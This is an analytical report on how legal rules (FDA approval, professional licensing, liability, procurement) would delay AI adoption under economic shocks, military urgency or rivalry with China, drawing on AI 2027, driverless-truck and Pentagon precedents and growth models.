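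*AI 2027* does name the law used for another of its emergency measures. In August 2027 the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, if necessary, to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the race ending, this remains a contingency plan. In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes to stop using the suspect model, and the president uses the Act to transfer computing power so that the United States keeps its lead during the pause.

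The Defense Production Act gives the president less power than this scenario assumes. It lets the president make companies fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities, but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A president could perhaps order a company to rent its computers to OpenBrain, but would probably need a new law to take the data centres outright.

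AI 2027 also says that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its scenario. The step from the superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes nine months in the scenario, so it could take anywhere from less than two months to almost four years. Legal procedures would not speed up or slow down to match. In the fast case, superintelligence would arrive before Congress had finished its hearings. In the slow case, Congress could pass a law on special zones and the Supreme Court could rule on it before superintelligence arrived.

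*AI 2027* makes a legal assumption about late 2026 that can already be compared with events. In the scenario, the Department of Defense hires the fictional company OpenBrain for more work, but bureaucracy and procurement slow the integration. In reality, the department avoided most procurement rules when it hired four AI companies in mid-2025, but a year later its staff's access to models still lagged behind the public's. The scenario was therefore too pessimistic about contracts but roughly right about integration.

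### Scenarios in which the rules get stricter

In CFG's "Decentralised mayhem", a research group removes the safeguards from a freely published AI model in December 2027. Criminals use the unrestricted versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. By mid-2028 the United States, the European Union and China have passed matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

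A single country might manage this, since governments often tighten rules quickly after an accident. Three legislatures agreeing on the same threshold within about six months would be remarkable, given that the EU took 250 days just to postpone some of its own rules. In CFG's scenario, the major powers also tolerate hackers' attacks on their rivals, which makes their agreement even harder to explain. The new laws do nothing about the model that caused the crisis, because its weights are already on the internet.

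CFG built its five scenarios systematically and asked outside experts for feedback. But it separated them by how fast AI improves and how many actors control it, neither of which concerns law. In this ending, the legal change seems to follow from the plot rather than from an analysis of how legislatures behave.

Rivalry can also speed up deployment without removing any rule. In the "Take-Off" scenario of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), countries or companies in a race give safety lower priority. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, warns that competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before governments have coherent policies. Such early spread is plausible only for work that no approval or licensing law already covers.

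In *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay the takeoff itself by agreeing to legal restrictions on what anyone can do with very large computing clusters. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, treats a joint regulatory regime with China as essential to the plan. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the plan's authors give it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

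The plan also limits economic growth to one doubling a year. This limit is generous, because the robot economy in the special zones of *AI 2027* would grow about that fast on its own, and Binder estimates a similar rate for a fully automated economy.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor all use of computing power, and how each side could destroy the other's clusters if the deal broke down, but contains almost nothing on how governments would permit or forbid a particular use. Suppose a hospital chain wanted to run a million AI doctors on a monitored cluster. The plan would need to settle who decides, by what standard and with what right of appeal. Without those rules, the legal delay could last anywhere from a day to forever.

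The deal itself could take years. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in December 1987. The treaty took effect within six months of signing, so the Senate's consent caused much less delay than the negotiations. *AI 2040* requires its deal before 2030, though it can be read as recommending this timetable rather than predicting it.

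### Whether slow adoption would last

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case that AI will stay out of important work for a long time. They argue that inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to change how they work each take time, and that the last takes longest. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

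Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Safety rules slow the adoption of such products, but Narayanan and Kapoor think careful organisations would be slow to adopt them anyway. If that is right, waiving a rule in an emergency would often do little to speed up adoption.

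In CFG's "A bright winter", AI progress stalls, and by 2029 doctors use AI for diagnosis "in regions where it's legal", checking its recommendations against their own. CFG attributes the slow adoption mainly to customisation, security reviews and staff training. It doesn't explain why AI diagnosis is legal in only some regions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two weaknesses as a guide to emergencies. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary times, when no government was desperate to use the technology. They also explicitly exclude military AI, where governments have relaxed their rules most readily. Their description could therefore hold for a country's hospitals while the one in *AI 2027* holds for its weapons factories.

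A more basic disagreement is whether AI could speed up its own adoption. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct building workers through every detail of constructing a factory. If AI can do that, a firm doesn't have to wait for its managers to learn a new way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could skip this learning, because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and nobody can safely learn dangerous work by making thousands of mistakes.

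In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes much more general and capable, and that a strong artificial general intelligence deployed soon would not be normal. Much of their dispute is therefore about how capable AI will get and when, which slow adoption of today's systems can't settle.

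### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shulman

An earlier argument about takeoff also depended partly on the law. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because people would put weaker AI systems to profitable use before anyone built a much stronger one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious.

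Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in conversations the institute published in late 2021 that he expected AI to become dangerous before it had much effect on economic output. One of his reasons was that regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy until it was too late to matter. On this view, legal barriers would keep the takeoff from showing up in GDP but would not slow it.

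Carl Shulman replied that software, finance and marketing are large industries where few rules prevent the use of AI. He added that licensed professionals could relay an AI's advice, so licensing would not keep AI out of medicine or law either.

Shulman's first point shows that AI could earn a great deal of money before a takeoff, but it doesn't get all the way to Christiano's doubling. Suppose the sectors open to AI make up a share *s* of the economy and the rest doesn't grow. For total output to double, the open sectors have to grow by a factor of

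(1 + *s*) / *s*

Software, finance and marketing make up very roughly 15% of American output. For total output to double in four years while the rest of the economy stayed flat, these sectors would have to grow to 7.7 times their size, or by 66% a year. If AI could enter half of the economy, that half would only have to triple. Shulman's second point therefore matters a great deal, because licensed professionals who relay AI advice would open a far larger share of the economy to AI.

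Events since 2025 support Shulman on software. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting "the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026". He is judging his own work, but programmers clearly did not have to wait for a regulator before using these agents. Finance is less clear. A bank can use AI to write reports or code without asking permission, but American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, which makes it risky to leave the decision to a model that nobody can explain.

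Doctors have also taken up AI without waiting for new laws. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of physicians said they had used it in 2024, up from 38% the year before. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, claimed in 2025 that over 40% of American physicians used the chatbot daily. This is close to what Shulman described, but many doctors use AI mainly for paperwork such as visit notes, and looking up a dosage is different from passing on a machine's diagnosis.

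Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about AI that works without a professional. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device based on a large language model, and AI prescribes only in small pilots. But the law explains less of the overall pattern of adoption than either man's argument suggests. Hotels don't need a licence to use a chatbot, but Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025, using US Census data, found that about one in four firms in the information sector used AI, roughly ten times the rate among hotels and restaurants.

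## Estimated lags under economic shock, military urgency and rivalry with China

Published scenarios rarely include estimates of how long a particular rule would last. The table below therefore gives this report's own rough estimates, which are based on past crises and depend on judgement about which precedent to choose and how to adjust it for AI.

Each estimate runs from the start of the pressure until one use of AI is lawful in practice in the United States, assuming that officials try to allow it:

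- **Approval:** the FDA lets companies sell a new kind of medical AI that has no older equivalent.
- **Licensing:** half the states let an AI prescribe without a clinician's signature. Under military urgency the estimate covers only federal hospitals, because a war gives states little reason to change their laws.
- **Liability:** the federal government limits or takes over an AI developer's liability.
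- **Procurement:** a government agency may use a newly released model on its own networks.

In this section, an economic shock means a sudden slump or shortage, and military urgency means a war or a confrontation that could become one. Rivalry means a close race with China without any single triggering event.

Driverless trucks provide the best evidence on rivalry. When a truck stops on a highway, federal rules require the driver to set out warning devices within ten minutes, which is impossible if there is no driver. In 2023 the truck developer Aurora and Alphabet's Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reports that the agency refused in December 2024 because the request lacked monitoring controls. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean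 Duffy announced a plan to cut red tape for automated vehicles, saying the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate" (Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). By October the Department of Transportation had issued a three-month waiver, which it then extended several times. On 7 October 2026 FMCSA granted a five-year exemption.

The first waiver came about six months after Duffy's announcement, but 21 to 33 months after the companies' request. The full exemption came 33 to 45 months after the request.

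The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, offers a similar test for procurement. In December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there. Both went live almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

In the table, the basis column explains the low, middle and high figures in that order.

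| Rule | Pressure | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Economic shock | 11 days | 3 months | 1 year | Median past lag with existing authority; 46 days for the 2020 privacy notice plus six weeks to choose a test; De Novo review | Low |
| Approval | Military urgency | 4 days | 6 weeks | 1 year | The CDC's coronavirus test; six weeks to choose a test; De Novo review | Low |
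| Approval | Rivalry | 6 months | 27 months | 45 months | Driverless trucks: Duffy's plan to first waiver; request to first waiver; request to exemption | Fair |
| Licensing | Economic shock | 2 months | 14 months | Never | Licence waivers of spring 2020; Utah's AI prescribing; states can refuse | Very low |
| Licensing | Military urgency | 20 days | 9 months | Never | Roosevelt's 1941 contract order; the Veterans Affairs licensing rule of 2020; Congress may have to act | Very low |
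| Licensing | Rivalry | 5 years | 14 years | Never | A compact on doctors' licences; average of that and nurses' independence; states can refuse | Very low |
| Liability | Economic shock | 11 days | 5 months | Never | Airline shield of 2001; median of five statutes; no general COVID-19 shield | Low |
| Liability | Military urgency | 4 days | 20 days | 5 months | Ukraine's tendering resolution; Roosevelt's 1941 order; swine flu act | Low |
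| Liability | Rivalry | 2 months | 3 years | Never | PREP Act; Price-Anderson Act; the stalled RISE Act | Very low |
| Procurement | Economic shock | 11 days | 3 months | 9 months | Median past lag with existing authority; 46 days to recognise the crisis plus 38 for Roosevelt's civilian order; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Low |
| Procurement | Military urgency | 8 days | 7 weeks | 5 months | Sum of the steps for a military planning model | Fair |
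| Procurement | Rivalry | 30 days | 9 months | 18 months | Hegseth's target; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil; former wait for classified networks | Fair |

"Fair" confidence means at least one precedent involves AI and the same kind of rule. "Low" means the precedents come mostly from other technologies. "Very low" means the middle figure also depends on an untested assumption or a loose analogy. The six weeks for choosing a test is a guess, because the FDA has not yet decided what evidence it wants.

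Utah took 20 months from creating its AI office to letting a chatbot renew prescriptions. The middle licensing estimate for an economic shock assumes a shock would make the average state as willing to act as Utah was without one. If each state then had the same chance of acting every month, and the average wait was 20 months, half would act within 0.69 × 20 ≈ 14 months.

Without a shock, two changes in medical licensing suggest a much longer wait. Within roughly five years, about half the states joined a compact that speeds up licensing for doctors who work in several states. Nurse practitioners took about four decades to win the right to work without a doctor's oversight in half the states. The middle figure of 14 years is the geometric mean of the two. Demand for AI doctors may be far stronger than demand for independent nurse practitioners, in which case 14 years would be much too long.

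The estimated lag for military liability is short because a 1958 law, descended from the First War Powers Act, already lets the government promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. An AI company that supplied the armed forces might get such a promise within weeks, but one that supplied hospitals would need a different law.

### Adjusting the precedents

The lag is usually shorter when officials already have the power to act. In past crises, the median was 11 days in those cases and 33 days when officials needed a statute. The approval and procurement estimates therefore start from cases where officials already had the power, and most of the liability estimates start from cases that needed a statute.

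The table also assumes that people see AI as a remedy, or at least don't blame it for the crisis. If they do blame it, the government may impose a ban first, and the length of the ban has to be added to the lag. The ban could last 18 days, as with Anthropic's Fable 5, or 616 days, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The number of jurisdictions matters most for licensing. On the same assumptions that give 14 months for half the states, the last of the 50 would act after

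20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 90 months

That is seven and a half years. A company that needs only one willing state could start within weeks.

AI might also speed up its own legalization by drafting rules, analysing test results and helping lobbyists. The lags in the table include no reduction for this, because opponents can also use AI to write objections and lawsuits. Much of the delay also has little to do with the amount of work. In May 2025 the Transportation Department began proposing to drop redundant rules, but a dozen minor changes to trucking rules, including an end to the requirement to carry a spare fuse, took effect only on 23 March 2026, according to Land Line's *FMCSA moves forward with regulatory purge* (2026).

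The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recently proposed to stop requiring manual turn-signal controls in vehicles that only a computer can drive. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that the agency had received about 30 comments by 2 November. An AI could summarise 30 comments in minutes, but the agency still had to accept new ones until 26 November. If AI halved the six weeks for choosing a test of medical AI, the middle estimate of the time to approval after an economic shock would fall by about a quarter.

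### Driverless freight after an economic shock

Suppose a shock leaves shops short of goods because too few truck drivers can work, and officials want driverless trucks to fill the gap.

An ordinary recession would instead make legal barriers last longer. People would buy less, trucks would carry less freight, and drivers would lose their jobs. Unions would then find it easier to win support for bills like the one the Teamsters backed in Nevada in 2025, which would have required a trained human operator in every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. Hayek reports that the bill passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly.

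In a shortage, the federal steps would take almost no time. Any qualifying company can use the beacon exemption until October 2031 if it notifies FMCSA. The conditions listed in The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* include switching on the beacons within five minutes of a stop and reporting relevant crashes within five days. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak install their systems in ordinary production trucks, so they don't need the exemption from vehicle design standards that a robotaxi without a steering wheel needs.

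At least 26 states have less prescriptive rules for autonomous trucks than California, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* Aurora already runs autonomous trucks between Fort Worth and Phoenix, so the legal lag on that route would be close to zero.

California banned autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. The rules that replaced the ban had taken 8 to 13 years to develop, depending on how one counts. They require companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Dnistran, in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak had the first testing permits by mid-August, at most three and a half months after applying. The state issued the permits days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first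 self-driving trucks are already testing*).

Reports differ on how far the trucks have to drive. FreightWaves describes 500,000 miles of testing before commercial deployment, 100,000 of them in California. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* reports 500,000 miles in each of the two testing phases. On the stricter reading, 20 trucks that each drove 500 miles a day would need

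500,000 / (20 × 500) = 50 days

for each phase. If the two remaining permits also took three and a half months each, a company that already had its first permit could start commercial service after about ten months. With only five trucks it would take 20 months.

A governor could shorten this by suspending the rules. If officials needed 46 days to recognise the crisis, as in 2020, and the governor then acted within 11 days, as New York's did on doctors' licences, driverless freight could be lawful in California within 57 days. However, California law allows such suspensions only in a disaster or when people or property are in extreme peril, and it excludes emergencies caused by a labour dispute. Empty pharmacies might qualify, but high unemployment or a drivers' strike probably would not.

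For a route from Dallas to Los Angeles, the lag after a shortage would therefore be about two months at the low end, ten months in the middle and 20 months at the high end. Much of the benefit could come sooner, because a human driver could take over at the Arizona-California border for roughly the last 230 of the 1,440 miles.

Up to 23 other states would have to clarify or change their laws, and some legislatures meet only every two years. Congress could act faster. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would stop states from prohibiting automated driving systems and let companies carry paid freight during testing, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. After a severe shock, Congress might pass such a bill in about a month, judging by how quickly it passed statutes in earlier crises.

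But the supply of trucks would limit driverless freight long after most of the law had changed. Hayek reports that Aurora has about 20 self-driving trucks on the road and aims for 200 by the end of 2026. The United States has roughly three million heavy trucks that pull trailers, so even 200 would be less than one in 10,000.

### A new model for military planners

Suppose China blockades Taiwan on the day an American company releases a much better AI model. Military officers want to use it on secret networks to plan supply routes and compare possible campaigns.

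MeriTalk reports that department guidance on software development bars staff from entering non-public code or documentation into AI services outside the department's systems, so they could not use the public version of the model for such work. An official would first have to authorize the model for a classified network.

The contract may already exist. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on secret and top-secret networks, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. For a model from one of these companies, the steps might take this many days:

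| Step | Low | Middle | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the need | 0 | 3 | 14 | A blockade has a clear date |
| Decide to use the model | 1 | 7 | 14 | The secretary can decide alone |
| Sign a contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | An agreement is already in place |
| Authorize it for a secret network | 7 | 30 | 90 | The department's targets, and what new suppliers report |
| Wait for a court | 0 | 0 | 0 | Few people could sue |
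| Complete a supervised first phase | 0 | 7 | 30 | A guess |
| **Total** | **8** | **47** | **148** | |

Authorization accounts for most of the total lag. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report, says that newer suppliers now get onto classified networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. The process sped up after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and losing a supplier that many staff relied on may have shortened it more than years of rivalry with China did. The low estimate uses a goal from Hegseth's anti-drone memo, which, according to ExecutiveGov, calls for a single process that approves tested systems in days or weeks.

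The middle estimate may be optimistic. ChatGPT took almost nine months to reach GenAI.mil, even though the United States was fighting in Iran for part of that time. Some of that delay was probably technical or commercial. The approved version covers only unclassified information. The Defense Department also needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September 2026 that about 90% had moved (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

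The president's June memorandum could also slow updates. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A new model version is presumably a material modification, so each one might need another approval, even though Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days.

The planning model would probably not need the special review for autonomous weapons, because officers would decide what to do with its plans. If officials wanted the AI to start attacks itself, the lag would be longer and much harder to estimate.

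Two other problems could add months. A company without an existing agreement would need a contract, which takes 60 to 90 days even under the faster procedure for prototypes. And the company with the much better model might refuse the department's terms, as Anthropic did.

Even after authorization, the model might be less useful than its civilian version. Vincent quotes an official who said 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no access to the official's email and no way to build AI agents.

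### Forecasts and official timetables

Forecasts of AI use are hard to compare with the table because they depend on technology and demand as well as on when rules change. Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report* expect autonomous vehicle deployment to still be limited in 2030. Both could be right, since 30,000 trucks would be about 1% of the national fleet. Aurora's forecast is also a way to attract investors.

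The table's middle estimate for approval under rivalry, 27 months, lies between two official timetables. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bipartisan House bill from May 2026, would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* says the bill would not itself authorize any truck to do anything new and would leave liability to the courts. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* reports that NHTSA has begun a three-year partnership to gather data for a national standard on automated vehicles. But agencies often miss deadlines, and the two-year period would begin only if the bill passed.

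The estimates can also be tested. If the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 marks the start of serious pressure, the middle estimate implies that the agency will authorize a new kind of generative medical AI by about November 2028. A forecasting platform could ask when the first such authorization will happen and, separately, when it would happen if a recession or a war came first. Comparing the answers would show how much forecasters expect a shock to change the date.

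### The assumption that changes the estimates most

The lags depend most on whether there is a sudden shock that AI looks able to remedy. The middle estimate under rivalry with China is about nine times as long as under an economic shock for approval, twelve times for licensing, seven times for liability and three times for procurement. Past lags were about a third as long where the authority to act already existed. AI's help with drafting and testing would shorten lags by perhaps a quarter.

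These ratios may overstate the effect, because the known crisis cases are mostly ones where officials relaxed a rule, while the evidence on rivalry includes attempts that failed or are still undecided. A fairer sample of crises would probably lengthen the middle estimates for an economic shock.

Rivalry could also cause a shock. If China demonstrated an AI weapon that American officials thought they couldn't match, the military estimates would apply to defence. They would be of little use for estimating lags in hospitals or courtrooms, where the demonstration would change hardly anything.

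### A rule that never yields

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and kept the ban through the oil shocks of the 1970s and the COVID-19 pandemic. Oregon introduced a similar ban in 1951. It let drivers serve themselves for about two months in spring 2020, when stations were short of attendants, then restored the ban and dropped it in 2023.

A rule like this can last indefinitely because it matters a great deal to the small group it protects and costs everyone else only a little at a time. A petrol station attendant could lose a job if the law changed, but few drivers would base their vote for governor on a few cents a gallon.

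The requirement for a clinician's signature could last for the same reason. If a doctor can review an AI's prescription in two minutes for $5, patients have little reason to campaign against the requirement, and doctors have good reason to defend it. Temporary waivers could also help preserve it, since each one would relieve the pressure in a crisis and then lapse. Even if demand outgrew the supply of doctors, a state could issue standing orders instead of repealing the requirement.

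## What a legal lag does to models of growth and takeoff

A legal lag matters more in a model when the thing it delays is growing faster. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold during an eight-month lag and 512-fold during a three-year lag. An economy that grows 3% a year is only 9% larger after three years.

A task horizon 512 times as long does not make an AI 512 times as valuable. Renewing a prescription, for example, takes only a few minutes, so a much longer horizon would not make each renewal more valuable. With a three-year delay, patients and clinics lose three years of use. If that use would have been worth $1 billion in the first year and grown 20% a year, they lose about $3.6 billion. For scientific research, the loss could grow faster, because longer horizons make new kinds of projects possible.

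### When the last barrier falls

Nobody knows in advance how long a rule will last, so a model should give each barrier a chance of falling instead of a fixed date. If a barrier has a constant hazard rate of *h* per year, the probability that it still stands after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)

Its median life is (ln 2)/*h*. At a rate of 0.5 a year, that is 1.39 years, or about 17 months. The rate estimated from the EU's delay of its AI duties and the unfinished fight over US state laws is similar, at 0.45 a year, but its margin of error is so wide that 0.5 is only illustrative.

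The rate could rise as AI improves, because each month of waiting costs more. If it starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* years, then

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*h*₀/*k*)(e^(*kt*) − 1)], with *k* = (ln 2)/*d*

median life = (1/*k*) ln(1 + *k* ln 2/*h*₀)

With a starting rate of 0.5 that doubles every four months, the median life drops from 17 months to about 8.

Most important uses of AI face several barriers. If there are ten, each with a mean life of two years, and they fall independently, the last one falls on average after

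2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 5.9 years

A rising hazard rate shortens this long wait much more than it shortens the life of a single barrier. The table gives the median time until every barrier has fallen:

| Number of barriers | Constant rate of 0.5 a year | Rate starts at 0.5 and doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 65 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 119 months | 18 months |

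The rate at which legal barriers fall doesn't have to rise smoothly. If we treat the middle estimates of how long it takes to approve a new medical AI as medians, the rate is about 0.3 a year under rivalry with China and 2.8 a year after an economic shock. A shock would also affect many barriers at once, so they would not fall independently.

Some rules, like New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, may never be repealed. If each barrier has a 10% chance of being permanent, the median life of a single barrier at the constant rate only rises from 17 to about 19 months. A modeller who used only the median would miss the 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten barriers is permanent.

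### Tasks that the law keeps for humans

A permanent barrier may still leave a lot of room for growth. Suppose the law reserves 5% of tasks for humans and AI does the rest. If the workers who used to do the other 95% move into the reserved tasks, those tasks will have 1/0.05 = 20 times as many workers. Output can then grow 20-fold before labour runs short, even if each unit of output needs a fixed amount of reserved work. Binder uses the same arithmetic for tasks that AI can't do.

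Output could grow even more if firms can partly make up for scarce human work by using more of everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a formula for this. If a fraction *f* of tasks stays with humans and AI provides practically unlimited work on the rest, output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is negative, and the lower it is, the harder it is to replace one task with another. With 10% of tasks left to humans and *ρ* = −1, output rises 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu think values below −2 are probably implausible, based on estimates of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour.

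The formula assumes that any freed worker can do the reserved tasks. A licensing law doesn't allow that, because a laid-off accountant can't start signing prescriptions. If only the current licence holders may do the reserved work, the amount of labour in those tasks stays the same, and the factor becomes *f*^(1/*ρ*). For 5% of tasks the results are as follows:

| How hard it is to replace reserved work | Any freed worker may do it | Only current licence holders may do it |
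|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard (*ρ* = −1) | 400-fold | 20-fold |
| Harder (*ρ* = −2) | 89-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Impossible | 20-fold | No growth |

The licence makes the possible gain 20 times smaller in every row. These gains are upper limits, since AI will not provide unlimited work. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing input on each task, output could not rise more than tenfold.

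Economists have modelled similar restrictions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives each type of skill its own limited supply of workers, although the bottlenecks there are physical tasks rather than legal ones. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu published in June 2023, the economist Matt Clancy imagines that machines instantly do half of the tasks needed to invent something. Innovation then takes half the time if the displaced workers can retrain to help with the other half, but doesn't speed up at all if they can't.

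The last column of the table is too pessimistic if licence holders can work faster with AI. A doctor who spends two minutes checking an AI's decision instead of 20 minutes making one can handle ten times as many patients, which would multiply each figure in that column by ten. New people can also qualify, but training a doctor takes seven years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in that time if licensing didn't hold it back.

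Binder's industrial economy could do without AI doctors and lawyers, but licences could matter for factories too. American states license electricians and plumbers, and usually require a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a large building. Growing 20-fold takes about 4.3 years at one doubling a year, and Binder expects people to have worked out how to automate the last few tasks by then. But working out how to automate a task doesn't help if the law is all that stops AI from doing it. Officials could avoid much of this problem by approving a standard factory design once and letting builders copy it.

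### Whether regulation could block explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises more than 30% in a year. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, and think regulation is "unlikely" to prevent it.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three ways governments might try to restrict AI: limiting large training runs, forbidding AI to do certain jobs without human supervision, and using copyright law to keep data from developers. They accept that this could work for a while, since training the most advanced models takes huge amounts of computing power that officials can find. Visible failures of AI systems might also frighten people into action.

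But they expect enforcement to get harder as training gets cheaper. They cite estimates that better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If it halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take about a thousandth of that in ten years, and officials would have to watch far more computers. Governments would also have strong reasons to allow AI, because it could multiply output many times and give them a military advantage.

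For these reasons Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control rather than to the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has been imperfect, and more countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite it. They also point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

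Both comparisons are better evidence about who can build AI than about who may use it. A model that is cheap to train is easier to hide, but a hospital can't easily hide that it uses one to treat patients. England tried to keep its machines from foreigners but let its own mills use them. Rules on domestic use can last longer. In 1865 Britain limited steam vehicles on country roads to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament did not free light motor vehicles from these rules until 1896.

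Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion allows for long delays, though. They only deny that there is good reason to expect regulation to hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Their threshold implies how long the rules would have to last. If automation eventually raises output 20-fold, growth averages less than 30% a year only if the rise takes longer than

ln 20 / ln 1.3 ≈ 11.4 years

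For a 100-fold rise, removing the legal barriers would have to take more than 17 years. Ten barriers that each last two years on average would not be enough, because the last one would fall after about six years on average.

Slow legal change could make growth more sudden later. If no other work can substitute for the tasks reserved for humans, and any person may do them, output doubles when the reserved share falls from 100% to 50% of tasks, and doubles again when it falls from 10% to 5%. The last few rules therefore hold back as much growth as the rules on the first half of tasks. Tamay Besiroglu argues in the debate with Clancy that productivity builds up behind such a bottleneck and is released when the bottleneck is removed. A statute can open a whole profession in one day, while a new technology usually takes years to spread.

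Binder's estimate of one doubling a year is well above the 30% threshold, though he measures physical output rather than GDP. The economy he models grows that fast because it can reinvest much more of its output. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if robots did the work and people still consumed half of the output.

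Binder says slow adoption by firms may delay this explosion but not stop it. He is a little more cautious about the law, saying it would be "very hard" to stop the explosion completely because some country would always be tempted to allow the robots. Forethought's summary of an interview with him goes further and describes doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

A person who reposted that interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The claim that some country would allow one also depends on which country it is. Only a few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and a small state that welcomed robots would have to buy the chips or machines from countries that might refuse to sell.

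### Many small delays

Clancy and Besiroglu disagree mainly about how quickly small obstacles would be overcome. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would be at least ten times as fast as in the past century for a decade or more. Clancy gave this a 10% to 20% chance.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Some are legal, such as planning permission, drug trials and professional licences. Others are shortages of training data or the time crops need to grow. He doesn't think any one of them would prevent explosive growth, but thinks they might together. He expects governments to update their rules eventually, through slow democratic politics.

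Besiroglu replies that the possible gains would create "powerful incentives for eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". Clancy answers that this assumes AI is already powerful enough to change politics. If legal barriers keep AI's benefits small, voters may not see how much they would gain without them, and the incentive to remove the barriers stays weak.

If Clancy is right that incentives stay weak, the constant rate in the hazard-rate table is the better model, and going from 10 barriers to 100 adds four and a half years. If Besiroglu is right, the rate rises and the extra 90 barriers add only about three months. Industries that need no permission, such as software, could settle part of this disagreement by showing the public what AI can do.

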